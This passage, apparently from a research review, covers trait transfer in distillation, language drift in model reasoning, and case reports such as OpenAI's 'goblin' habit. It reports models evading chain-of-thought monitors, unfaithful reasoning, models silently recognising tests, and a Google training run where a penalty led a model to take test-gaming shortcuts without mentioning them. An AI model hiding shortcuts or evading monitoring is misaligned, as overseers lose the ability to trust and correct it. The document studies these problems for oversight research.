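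Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) address that harder case in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They use one teacher to produce datasets for several tasks, fine-tune the same base model separately on each, and record how the weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, because the teacher has it whatever the task. The changes due to skills should vary, since tasks such as summarising news and solving mathematics problems require different skills.

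The method therefore looks for a direction in which the change is consistent, even if small. In simplified form, it divides the average change in each direction by that change's variance across the datasets. Suppose the change due to the trait averages 1 with a variance of 0.01, and the change due to a skill averages 6 with a variance of 10. The skill has the larger average, but after the division the trait scores 100 and the skill 0.6.

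Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences and ten tasks. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from the weight changes for the tenth. The preference disappeared, and performance did not drop on the tasks they could score. They could also identify an unknown preference by greatly exaggerating the change along this direction. The model then mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

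*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also describes reading a trait from the student's weight changes, without the training data. Both methods need access to the weights, which outside auditors often lack. Egan and colleagues' method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. They have tested it on only one 7-billion-parameter model, and each teacher received the same instruction for all its tasks. A trait that appears only in certain situations, like the French answers, might not leave a consistent enough mark for the method to find.

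## Evidence on whether reasoning stays readable

A model's chain of thought may reveal a plan or habit that an auditor could not find in its training data, but only if the auditor can understand the text. Training the model on its own rewarded attempts could make the text harder to understand, because the reward depends on the answer and not on whether the reasoning is readable.

### How a reward for answers changes the language

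Suppose a model π receives a question x with the correct answer y. Its expected reward is the sum, over every reasoning text z that it might write, of

π(z | x) × π(y | x, z).

This is the probability of writing z multiplied by the probability of then giving the correct answer. The wording of z matters only through its effect on the answer. If plain English leads to the right answer 60% of the time and a private shorthand does so 70% of the time, training moves the model towards the shorthand. If both work equally well, their proportions can still drift randomly, as those of two correct solutions do under a perfect verifier. The method used for R1-Zero also gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, so even an odd phrase that contributed nothing to the answer becomes more likely.

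Researchers saw models drift away from readable language years before reasoning models existed. In 2017, Mike Lewis and co-workers at Facebook trained two chatbots to bargain over items such as books and hats. When both bots learned from the reward for a good deal, their language moved away from English. In 2020, Angeliki Lazaridou and co-workers found that words could change their meaning when models learned to play cooperative games in which one model describes an object and another has to pick it out. In 2025, R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, which showed the problem in a large model trained on mathematics and code, where no second player has to understand the text.

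### A measure of drift and three theorems

The fullest analysis comes from Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). They treat human language as a fixed distribution P over pairs of reasoning texts and answers, and define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = average over questions x of Σ P(z, y | x) × ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

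where the sum covers all such pairs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people would, and large if the model almost never writes things that people often write. Nobody can calculate it, because P is unknown. The theorems only require that every text up to some maximum length has at least a tiny probability in human language.

Under reward training, drift has no upper limit:

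sup LD(πₙ) = ∞,

where the supremum covers every sequence of models, from a given starting model to πₙ, whose expected reward never falls. To prove this, Sullivan and Koller imagine an ideal model that always gives the right answer, but only after the reasoning that people would be least likely to write. They blend this model with the starting model in ever larger proportions. The reward never falls, and the drift grows forever.

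Fine-tuning on a fixed dataset does have a limit. For any dataset and starting model there is a finite number γ such that

LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

for every sequence of models whose fit to the data never gets worse. A model that has to keep predicting the same texts cannot move arbitrarily far from them, and those texts are a fixed distance from human language.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift always costs some reward. If R(π) is the expected reward, then for every limit ε there is a looser limit δ with

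max R(π) where LD(π) ≤ δ > max R(π) where LD(π) ≤ ε.

To earn the maximum reward, a model must give the right answer with certainty. People always have some chance of answering differently, and a model that gives zero probability to something people might write has infinite drift. Any finite limit on drift therefore rules out a model that earns the maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers at the frontier cannot make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

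That conclusion does not follow, because the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 99% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but answers wrongly once in a million attempts. Its drift is about 0.08. If its error rate fell to zero, its drift would become infinite, even though its reasoning had not changed. A developer who capped drift at 0.08 would lose one correct answer in a million compared with a model that makes no errors.

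Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone, but they still count it as language drift. They argue that if a model repeated the usual human reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then answered correctly, it would be using the words in a new sense. But a model could instead learn to write the rare human reasoning that works. If people solve a problem 1% of the time and a model solves it 99% of the time by writing their successful solutions more often, its drift is about 4.5, yet a person could read every word. A model that writes like a person half the time and writes gibberish the other half has a drift of at most 0.69. The measure reflects how much of ordinary human behaviour a model has abandoned, so it is a poor guide to how much of the model's text people can read.

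The theorem on reward training is sounder, but it shows only that nothing in the reward prevents unlimited drift, not that training will cause it. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Their analysis covers rewards that depend only on the answer, whereas developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

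### When the fine-tuning data have drifted

Fine-tuning ties a model to its data, so it protects readable language only if the data are readable. In distillation, a student that imitates its teacher perfectly has the same drift as the teacher. If developers give the student its own reward training and use it as the next teacher, each round starts where the last one ended. The limit γ is finite for any one dataset, but it depends on how far that dataset is from human language. Since reward training puts no ceiling on the teacher's drift, no single γ holds for every round. Keeping only texts that lead to correct answers would not solve this, because strange reasoning can also lead to a correct answer.

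Even for a single dataset, γ can be too large to be informative. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human language and its probability in the data. If each token of a 1,000-token text is 10% more likely in human language than in the data, the ratio for the whole text is 1.1^1000, or about 10^41.

Mixing human-written reasoning into the fine-tuning data gives a better guarantee. If it makes up a share α of the data and the student learns the mixture perfectly, the student's drift is at most ln(1/α), however far the teacher has drifted and however many rounds have passed. With 10% human reasoning, the limit is 2.3. But the guarantee lasts only until the next round of reward training, and the student would stay within that limit even if nine in ten of its texts were unreadable. Discarding or rewriting the teacher's unreadable texts before fine-tuning would address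 readability more directly.

### A guessing test with three small models

Sullivan and Koller tested their ideas on small base models from Meta (Llama-3.2-1B), Google (Gemma 3 1B) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5-1.5B). They used two methods to train each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One method rewarded correct answers, and the other fine-tuned the model on worked solutions. They ran each combination of model and method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total.

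To measure how readable the reasoning was, the researchers cut each text off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. They showed the partial text, without the question, to three small chat models and asked them to guess the final answer. A guess counted if it matched the writing model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A second test used the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers.

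The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and the difference in readability between the two methods. The readability differences are areas under a curve across the cut-off points, so −0.24 does not mean 24 percentage points. A negative number means the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, counting first or last answers | 8% | 3% | 61% |
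| Accuracy after reward training | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability to chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Readability to chat models, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Readability to other runs | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Readability to other runs, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Qwen differed because it could already solve many of the problems. After answering a question, the untrained models went on to invent new questions and answer those, and the reward counted only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was correct in 41% of cases and its last in another 20%, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn new ways of solving the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour, and hardly at all when training only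 draws out what the model can already do. The results fit this explanation, but Qwen was the only one of the three models in the latter situation, and it was also the largest and by far the best at mathematics.

The test with other runs checks whether drift takes the same course each time. Reward-trained versions of Llama and Gemma understood one another's reasoning less well than the fine-tuned versions did, although they had started from the same weights and trained on the same problems. The fine-tuned versions had all imitated the same solutions, which gave them a common style, while each reward-trained version could develop its own habits. Among the Qwen models, however, the reward-trained versions understood one another better. An auditor therefore can't assume that one version of a model will interpret another's reasoning well.

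The experiment shows a real change in the text, but the readers were models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and people might have had no trouble reading it. In one example, a reward-trained Llama wrote "2 - 25 = 23" instead of 25 − 2 = 23. In another, it kept referring to the cost of a dog when the question gave only the price of grooming. Both final answers were right, and a person can easily see what went wrong in the working. Part of the measured gap may also reflect style, since chat models have probably been trained on many solutions like those used for fine-tuning.

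Sullivan and Koller checked that the models were using their reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with text written for a different question, the reward-trained Llama models' probability of giving the original answer typically fell by around 60 percentage points. They did not test the theorem about the loss of performance from limiting drift. The best evidence for that loss is still DeepSeek's finding that rewarding consistent language slightly lowered performance. This evidence is ambiguous because R1-Zero's language mixing may not be drift in Sullivan and Koller's sense. They point out that bilingual people also mix languages.

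### How readable large models are

In 2025, Jose reported that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages in otherwise valid reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller's summary of the paper, removing these passages considerably lowered performance, which suggests that the models were using text that people could not read. Such use would be much stronger evidence of a private language than muddled sentences alone.

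The result for DeepSeek-R1 did not replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with Jose's code but a different company hosting the model. R1 answered 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning, with higher scores for less readable text. The average score fell from 4.3 in Jose's data to 2.3. No text scored above 5, whereas about a fifth of Jose's had scored 7 or more. R1 also answered more questions correctly, and its error rate on the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable fell from 78% to 48%.

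The most likely explanation is that the first host set up the model incorrectly, so it sometimes produced nearly random words. This can happen to any model, regardless of its training. Jose replied that the rerun was convincing and that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. In a comment on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another researcher reports similar difficulty reproducing the R1 results. Jose still finds it interesting that models seemed to get some use from illegible text, and notes that such text could help a model even if readable reasoning would help it more.

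Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, also found R1 highly readable. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate reasoning on difficult tests from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether the user can follow it and it stays in the language of the question) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps a person would need to reach the answer). As percentages of the maximum, R1 scored 99.2 for legibility and 98.1 for coverage. The other four models scored 97.3 to 99.9 for legibility and 95.3 to 99.4 for coverage. No text received less than half marks for legibility, though R1 occasionally switched to Chinese.

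Emmons and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the five models, but a second rater gave similar results. Their method also detected text that they had deliberately scrambled or translated into an invented language. However, they scored only correct answers, so they would have missed reasoning that became incoherent and led to a wrong answer. They also could not include models whose full reasoning is private.

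Some of the strangest examples come from those private models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research found that words such as "illusions", "marinade" and "watchers" were massively overrepresented in the reasoning of OpenAI models, often with several meanings. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage from GPT-5 that is hard to make sense of. In nostalgebraist's experience, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 on hard science questions usually starts out odd but readable and soon becomes unintelligible, while R1's stays fluent. Because the same words keep coming back, this looks more like drift than like a server fault. Drift can also affect text meant for users, who complain of a "Claudish" style in Anthropic's models.

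Reasoning can be grammatical and still be hard for a weaker reader to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models longer and longer parts of 84,396 reasoning texts by 12 open models and measured how often the small models then reached the correct answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (the correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after accounting for length). OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th of the 12 for helpfulness, though Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7 for legibility. It probably leaves out steps that only a strong reader can fill in.

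The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and wrote the most helpful reasoning, so greater accuracy does not have to make reasoning less helpful. The result still matters for monitoring because developers like to use small, cheap models to check large ones. Helpful reasoning also tended to be easier for weak models to verify in mathematics and logic, though less so on tasks that depended on facts.

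Reward training can make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested several model families and found that reasoning sometimes became a better guide to a model's behaviour early in training. The gains depended on varied training data that included instruction-following examples, and were independent of gains in ability. They came mainly from more predictable responses and closer attention to the question. There was little sign that the models relied more on their written reasoning. These findings are consistent with Sullivan and Koller's theorems, which concern what training permits, but they are evidence against the idea that greater ability inevitably makes reasoning unreadable.

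### Readable reasoning can still be misleading

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations argue for keeping models' reasoning readable. Because current models reason in ordinary language, people and other models can check that reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour before a model acts. Korbak and colleagues call this opportunity fragile because changes in training or model design could end it, and they want standard tests to track it. OpenAI has adopted part of this proposal, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes measuring, both during training and before release, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour.

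Fluent text can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". The models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the consistent preference for one answer suggests that something other than the stated argument decided it. A person who read only one of the arguments would have no reason to suspect this.

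Odd-looking text may also faithfully record steps that the model needs, and a reader who learned its conventions could follow them, as with SYNTH's arrows and circles. But nobody plans or explains the habits that a model develops under reward training. Efforts to prevent drift can also make the reasoning less faithful. If a developer rewards natural-sounding reasoning, the model learns to write what a reader wants to see, and it may then do the useful part of its thinking outside the written text.

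The main reply to doubts about faithfulness comes from Emmons and colleagues, who argue that on sufficiently difficult tasks a model needs the written text to work out its answer, much as a person needs paper for long division, so it has to reveal its reasoning. A model can choose between two answers to a simple comparison without writing anything useful, but it is harder for it to form a complicated plan that way. On this view, Arcuschin and colleagues' examples matter more for everyday explanations than for the most dangerous behaviour.

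This reply weakens as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and is harder to monitor overall. According to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the decline in monitorability appears across most output lengths.

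Astra's ability to control what it writes seems to be a bigger problem than language drift. OpenAI found no sign of a hidden code in ordinary-looking text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that when told to alter its reasoning in some way, Astra complied 60.9% of the time for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in the company's alignment evaluations Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. But *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

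Changes in model design could eliminate readable reasoning. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until models reason in steps that people cannot see. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for reasoning that people can monitor. Such a model could write flawless English and still be harder to audit than R1-Zero, which mixes languages.

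Developers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so. The Decoder reports that the tool detected such recognition more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, and that in most of them the model hardly ever mentioned it in its reasoning.

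This is a partial fallback at best. It requires access to the model's internals, and Lindsey writes that improving and evaluating such methods has become more urgent. The tool's training also has the weakness that causes language drift. It rewards how well the second copy rebuilds the activations, and doesn't directly reward descriptions for being readable or true. The two copies could in principle settle on a private code, as Lazaridou's players began to do. So far, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have found that the descriptions remain readable and become more informative during training, and they checked several by other methods.

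## Case reports from deployed models

A case report usually starts with an effect, often something users found odd, whereas an experiment starts with a cause that researchers chose to test. The developer then has to look for the cause among many changes made at once. Outsiders rarely have the training data and reward scores needed for this search, so they depend on what the developer publishes.

### OpenAI's goblins

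After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few of its metaphors asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not look alarming at the time, and no drop in test scores had signaled a problem.

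A larger rise came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the creatures were concentrated in responses from one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. This personality, called "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. Its instructions, which asked for playful language, explained part of the difference.

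OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. That percentage doesn't show how large the advantage was. But even a tiny advantage can matter if training scores each answer relative to others for the same task, as DeepSeek's method does. That method divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so when the answers are otherwise equal, a slight bonus for mentioning goblins has as much effect as a large one. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training works this way.

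The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the model used the creature words with and without those instructions, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit remained much rarer without the instructions, but it had spread beyond the setting where the model was rewarded.

OpenAI describes a five-step loop that could reinforce such a habit. The evidence is stronger for the early steps than for the last two.

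| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward to do this |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain a distinctive verbal habit | OpenAI measured higher rewards for creature words in most datasets |
| 3. The habit becomes more common in the model's training attempts | OpenAI measured a rise with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| 4. Developers reuse model-written attempts for fine-tuning | OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data |
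| 5. The model becomes more inclined to repeat the habit | OpenAI inferred this and reports no comparison with a model trained without those examples |

The third step could explain the spread without any reuse of data. The same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, so a change learned in one setting can easily affect the other. Reuse would then add to the effect and carry it into later models, but OpenAI does not estimate how much it added or say what share of the creature examples in the fine-tuning data came from answers that the faulty reward had favoured. Some of those examples were probably appropriate, since people do ask about fantasy games and folklore.

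GPT-5.5 inherited the habit because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. The public version never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. This is good evidence that GPT-5.5 acquired the habit during training, but weaker evidence that the fine-tuning data was the source, because OpenAI may still have been using the faulty reward for part of that training.

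OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, after which the creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. Its search had also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of these and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The instruction suppresses the words without changing the weights, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted to remove it. Filtering changes what the model learns, but the experiments on subliminal learning give some reason to doubt that removing a word from the data always removes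 the preference behind it.

In the goblin case a rare word became common, which is the opposite of the loss of rare items in a closed loop. The case also shows that a reward can supply new information and still make a model worse in a way nobody intended. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, and this one was unusually easy to notice because a goblin stands out in an answer about accounting. If the reward had slightly favoured one brand of software or one side of a medical debate, users would have had much less reason to complain, and OpenAI would not have had an obvious word to search for.

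### Google's penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in a training run at Google. A penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also affected the reasoning it wrote before its answer. A shortcut here means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, such as by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

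Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not for a production model, so the results do not describe Argon itself. Google revisited the run to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's reasoning.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% during training |
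| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% during training |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Shortcuts were becoming more common, but someone who counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have concluded that the model was becoming much more honest. If shortcuts rose by 26%, as suspicious features did, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. The count of suspicious words fell much further, so the model was probably also writing less about the shortcuts it still mentioned, or describing them in other words.

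A simple example shows why training would have this effect. Suppose an honest attempt passes the test half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while a shortcut always passes, for a reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.6 for mentioning the shortcut, a model that takes it openly gets 0.4, which is less than the average for an honest attempt. The penalty therefore discourages open shortcuts as intended, but a model that takes the shortcut without mentioning it still gets the full reward of 1.

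Google also had a comparable run from after it hid the model's thoughts, and in that run mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. Reinforcement learning alone might have shortened or changed the reasoning, so this comparison makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the decline. But two small runs are too few to predict how large the effect would be in another model or with a different penalty.

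The case is useful because Google examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. Someone reading only the reasoning would have found 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end, and could not have known how many they had missed. An auditor needs an independent check of what the model did to know how far to trust its explanations. Such checks are feasible for code but much harder for tasks where a shortcut leaves no obvious trace in the result.

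thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes Google's policy of not training directly against its reasoning monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. This should prevent the particular mistake above if developers follow it in every run. It may not remove subtler pressure, which thezvi mentions as one possible reason why monitoring is becoming harder. By the same account, Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often evade monitoring when motivated to do so, at some cost to its performance on hard tasks. The earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro was even better at controlling its reasoning than current models, according to Cheng, and nobody knew because the benchmark for this ability did not exist when Google released it.

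### Claudish

In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models increasingly complained about a dense, jargon-filled style that they called "Claudish". Sullivan and Koller take an example from *English ↔ Claudish*, a joke translator by ProgramAsWeights. The sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge.

Part of the complaint is about favourite words. In *Claudialect*, Jadhav (2026) reports a user's count of "load-bearing", which rose from 0.5 per 10,000 words in Claude Opus 4.6 to 12.0 in Opus 4.7. The count comes from only one person, and different tasks could explain some of the rise. Still, a formal complaint appeared in April, a discussion of how to stop Claude using the word drew 229 comments, and users were still reporting it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Jadhav considers the jump itself beyond doubt.

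A June 2026 post on slhck.info describes two problems in Claude's writing that no list of words would catch. According to the post, Claude tended to compress its sentences into mostly nouns and technical slang, especially after long stretches of reasoning or tool use. When revising a document, it also tended to write for someone who had read the previous version. For example, it might write in a heading that a cause had been "misstated" when the new reader had never seen the original statement. These habits hinder auditing more than an overused metaphor does, because every sentence can be grammatical and the reader still can't work out what Claude is claiming.

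Xataka's *Ha nacido el "Claudés"*, which draws on the newsletter User Mag, says that the style became much more noticeable with the release of Claude Fable 5. Programmers often find it cheaper to learn the jargon than to pay for the model to explain every message again. One start-up founder considered asking job applicants to translate a paragraph of it, to test how much they had worked with coding agents. Managers and outside auditors who lack that experience may still be unable to read it.

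Counts of Claude's general writing style don't measure this problem well. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports the marketing agency Graphite's comparison of articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. The distance from human word use is zero if the model and human articles use each word equally often. "Tells" are words and patterns that occur at least twice as often in the model articles as in the human ones. Claude Opus 5 scored the articles for mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do.

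| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Human articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 | |
| Mannered prose | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 | 6.65 |
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 2.92 | 0.015 | | |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | | |

By the first measure, Astra's writing is about twice as far from human writing as Opus 5.5's. Yet Xataka describes OpenAI's Codex as clearer and more direct than Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both can be true, because a model can use ordinary words in unusual proportions and still be easy to understand. Graphite also studied articles for general readers, whereas most complaints about Claudish concern coding sessions. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) is therefore evidence that Claude's word choice has moved closer to human writing, but it doesn't show whether Claude's reports on programming tasks have become clearer.

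Anthropic says it worked on clarity and on following users' style preferences in Opus 5.5, according to menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”*. The article also reports measurements by Arena, a service that compares models. The average sentence shortened from 12.14 words to 10.03 and semicolons fell by 73%, but expressions such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common. Graphite also found that some habits faded while others grew. "Can help you" was eight times as frequent as in Opus 5, so removing the habits that users complain about may introduce new ones.

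The cause of Claudish is still unknown. Sullivan and Koller treat it as language drift, and their theory explains why reward training could allow it, but they did not train or examine a Claude model. The author on slhck.info guesses that reinforcement learning on code taught Claude to describe changes instead of explaining the current state. In *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, cmart (2026) considers whether many small choices by human raters produced it, but doubts that readers prefer it. Reusing model-written answers as fine-tuning data, as happened at OpenAI, could strengthen the habit whichever of these causes produced it.

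In 2025, users complained about an earlier Claude habit. Claude Code kept replying "You're absolutely right!", even to instructions that could not be right or wrong. A plausible cause is that human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them, as Anthropic research had found in 2023. That September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 after training aimed at reducing such flattery, and by the new year users were complaining about other phrases instead. Jadhav notes that this timing doesn't prove the release ended the habit. To trace the source of Claudish, Anthropic could use its reward models to score plain and jargon-filled versions of the same answer, then compare the style of models saved before and after each stage of training.

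### Models that name the wrong maker

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 often called itself ChatGPT. The AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that it did so in five of eight attempts. TechCrunch saw the same behaviour in its tests, and when it asked the model about DeepSeek's API, the model gave instructions for OpenAI's.

Many people took the model's claim to be ChatGPT as a sign that DeepSeek had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Distillation could cause this, because a student model that imitates a teacher's answers to "Who are you?" will learn to give the teacher's name. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it did not publish the details.

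Web contamination could produce the same mistake. By 2024, the web contained a huge number of conversations in which an AI assistant introduced itself as ChatGPT, and very few in which one introduced itself as DeepSeek. A model trained to predict such text would learn that an assistant's most likely name is ChatGPT. DeepSeek acknowledged that this model's web data contained answers from OpenAI's models, which fits this explanation. But the acknowledgement covers only pretraining, not the fine-tuning that turned the base model into a chatbot.

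Two earlier cases make the web explanation more credible in general. In December 2023, xAI's chatbot Grok refused a request, saying it violated OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said the company had accidentally collected ChatGPT outputs along with other web data. Google's Gemini, when asked in Chinese, sometimes identified itself as the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot. Google had little obvious reason to distill Baidu's model, so stray web text seems the likelier cause.

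A wrong name is therefore weak evidence of distillation. Suppose that 40% of models distilled from ChatGPT call themselves ChatGPT, and that 20% of models trained only on contaminated web pages do the same. Someone who initially put the chance of distillation at 25% should raise it to 40% after seeing the mistake. A correct name is also weak evidence against distillation, because a developer can remove the teacher's name from the training data or add a few examples with the right one. A developer may also distil ChatGPT by accident, by downloading a fine-tuning dataset without realising that somebody else generated it with ChatGPT.

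It is also hard to tell why models write alike. cmart claims that models distilled from Claude, such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, share its voice, but offers no evidence that distillation caused the resemblance. cmart adds that people may also be picking up the style. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng, whom Xataka cites, has noticed that Codex is starting to sound a little like Claude Code. This could be because Codex was trained on Claude's text from the web, or because both were trained in similar ways that favour similar language.

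Testing DeepSeek's base model before fine-tuning would help separate the explanations. If it already tended to continue an assistant's introduction with ChatGPT's name, pretraining data would be enough to explain the error. If the tendency appeared only after fine-tuning, distillation or a borrowed dataset would become more likely. Records of who requested which answers are better evidence, and Anthropic's complaint about 24,000 fraudulent accounts concerns such requests. An outside auditor usually has neither those records nor the training data, and cannot recover them by asking the model, because it may have learned what it says about its origins from someone else's chatbot.

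## Knowledge from self-play and machine-checked proof

The reward that led ChatGPT to mention goblins so often was an imperfect measure of style. In board games and formal mathematics, training can instead use an exact rule to score a model's output. Some models trained this way have learned mostly from their own output and become better than the best human players.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

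In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its developers had first trained it on human games. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and co-workers described in *Nature* in 2017, started with only random weights and the rules of Go, and learned by playing against itself.

Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability p for each legal move. It also produces a value v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The training loop has four steps:

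1. Before each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations. It spends more of them on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions.
2. The share of simulations spent on each move, π, gives a second and usually better set of probabilities. The program chooses its move from these.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
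4. For each position, training adjusts the network to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π × ln p, where the sum covers all legal moves.

The first part of the formula makes the value a better prediction of the result, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but the search finds that the move captures a large group and spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training raises that probability from 10% towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess and can look further ahead.

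After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. Silver and co-workers also trained a similar network on games by human experts. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day. Its departure from human play was an improvement as measured by the rules of Go.

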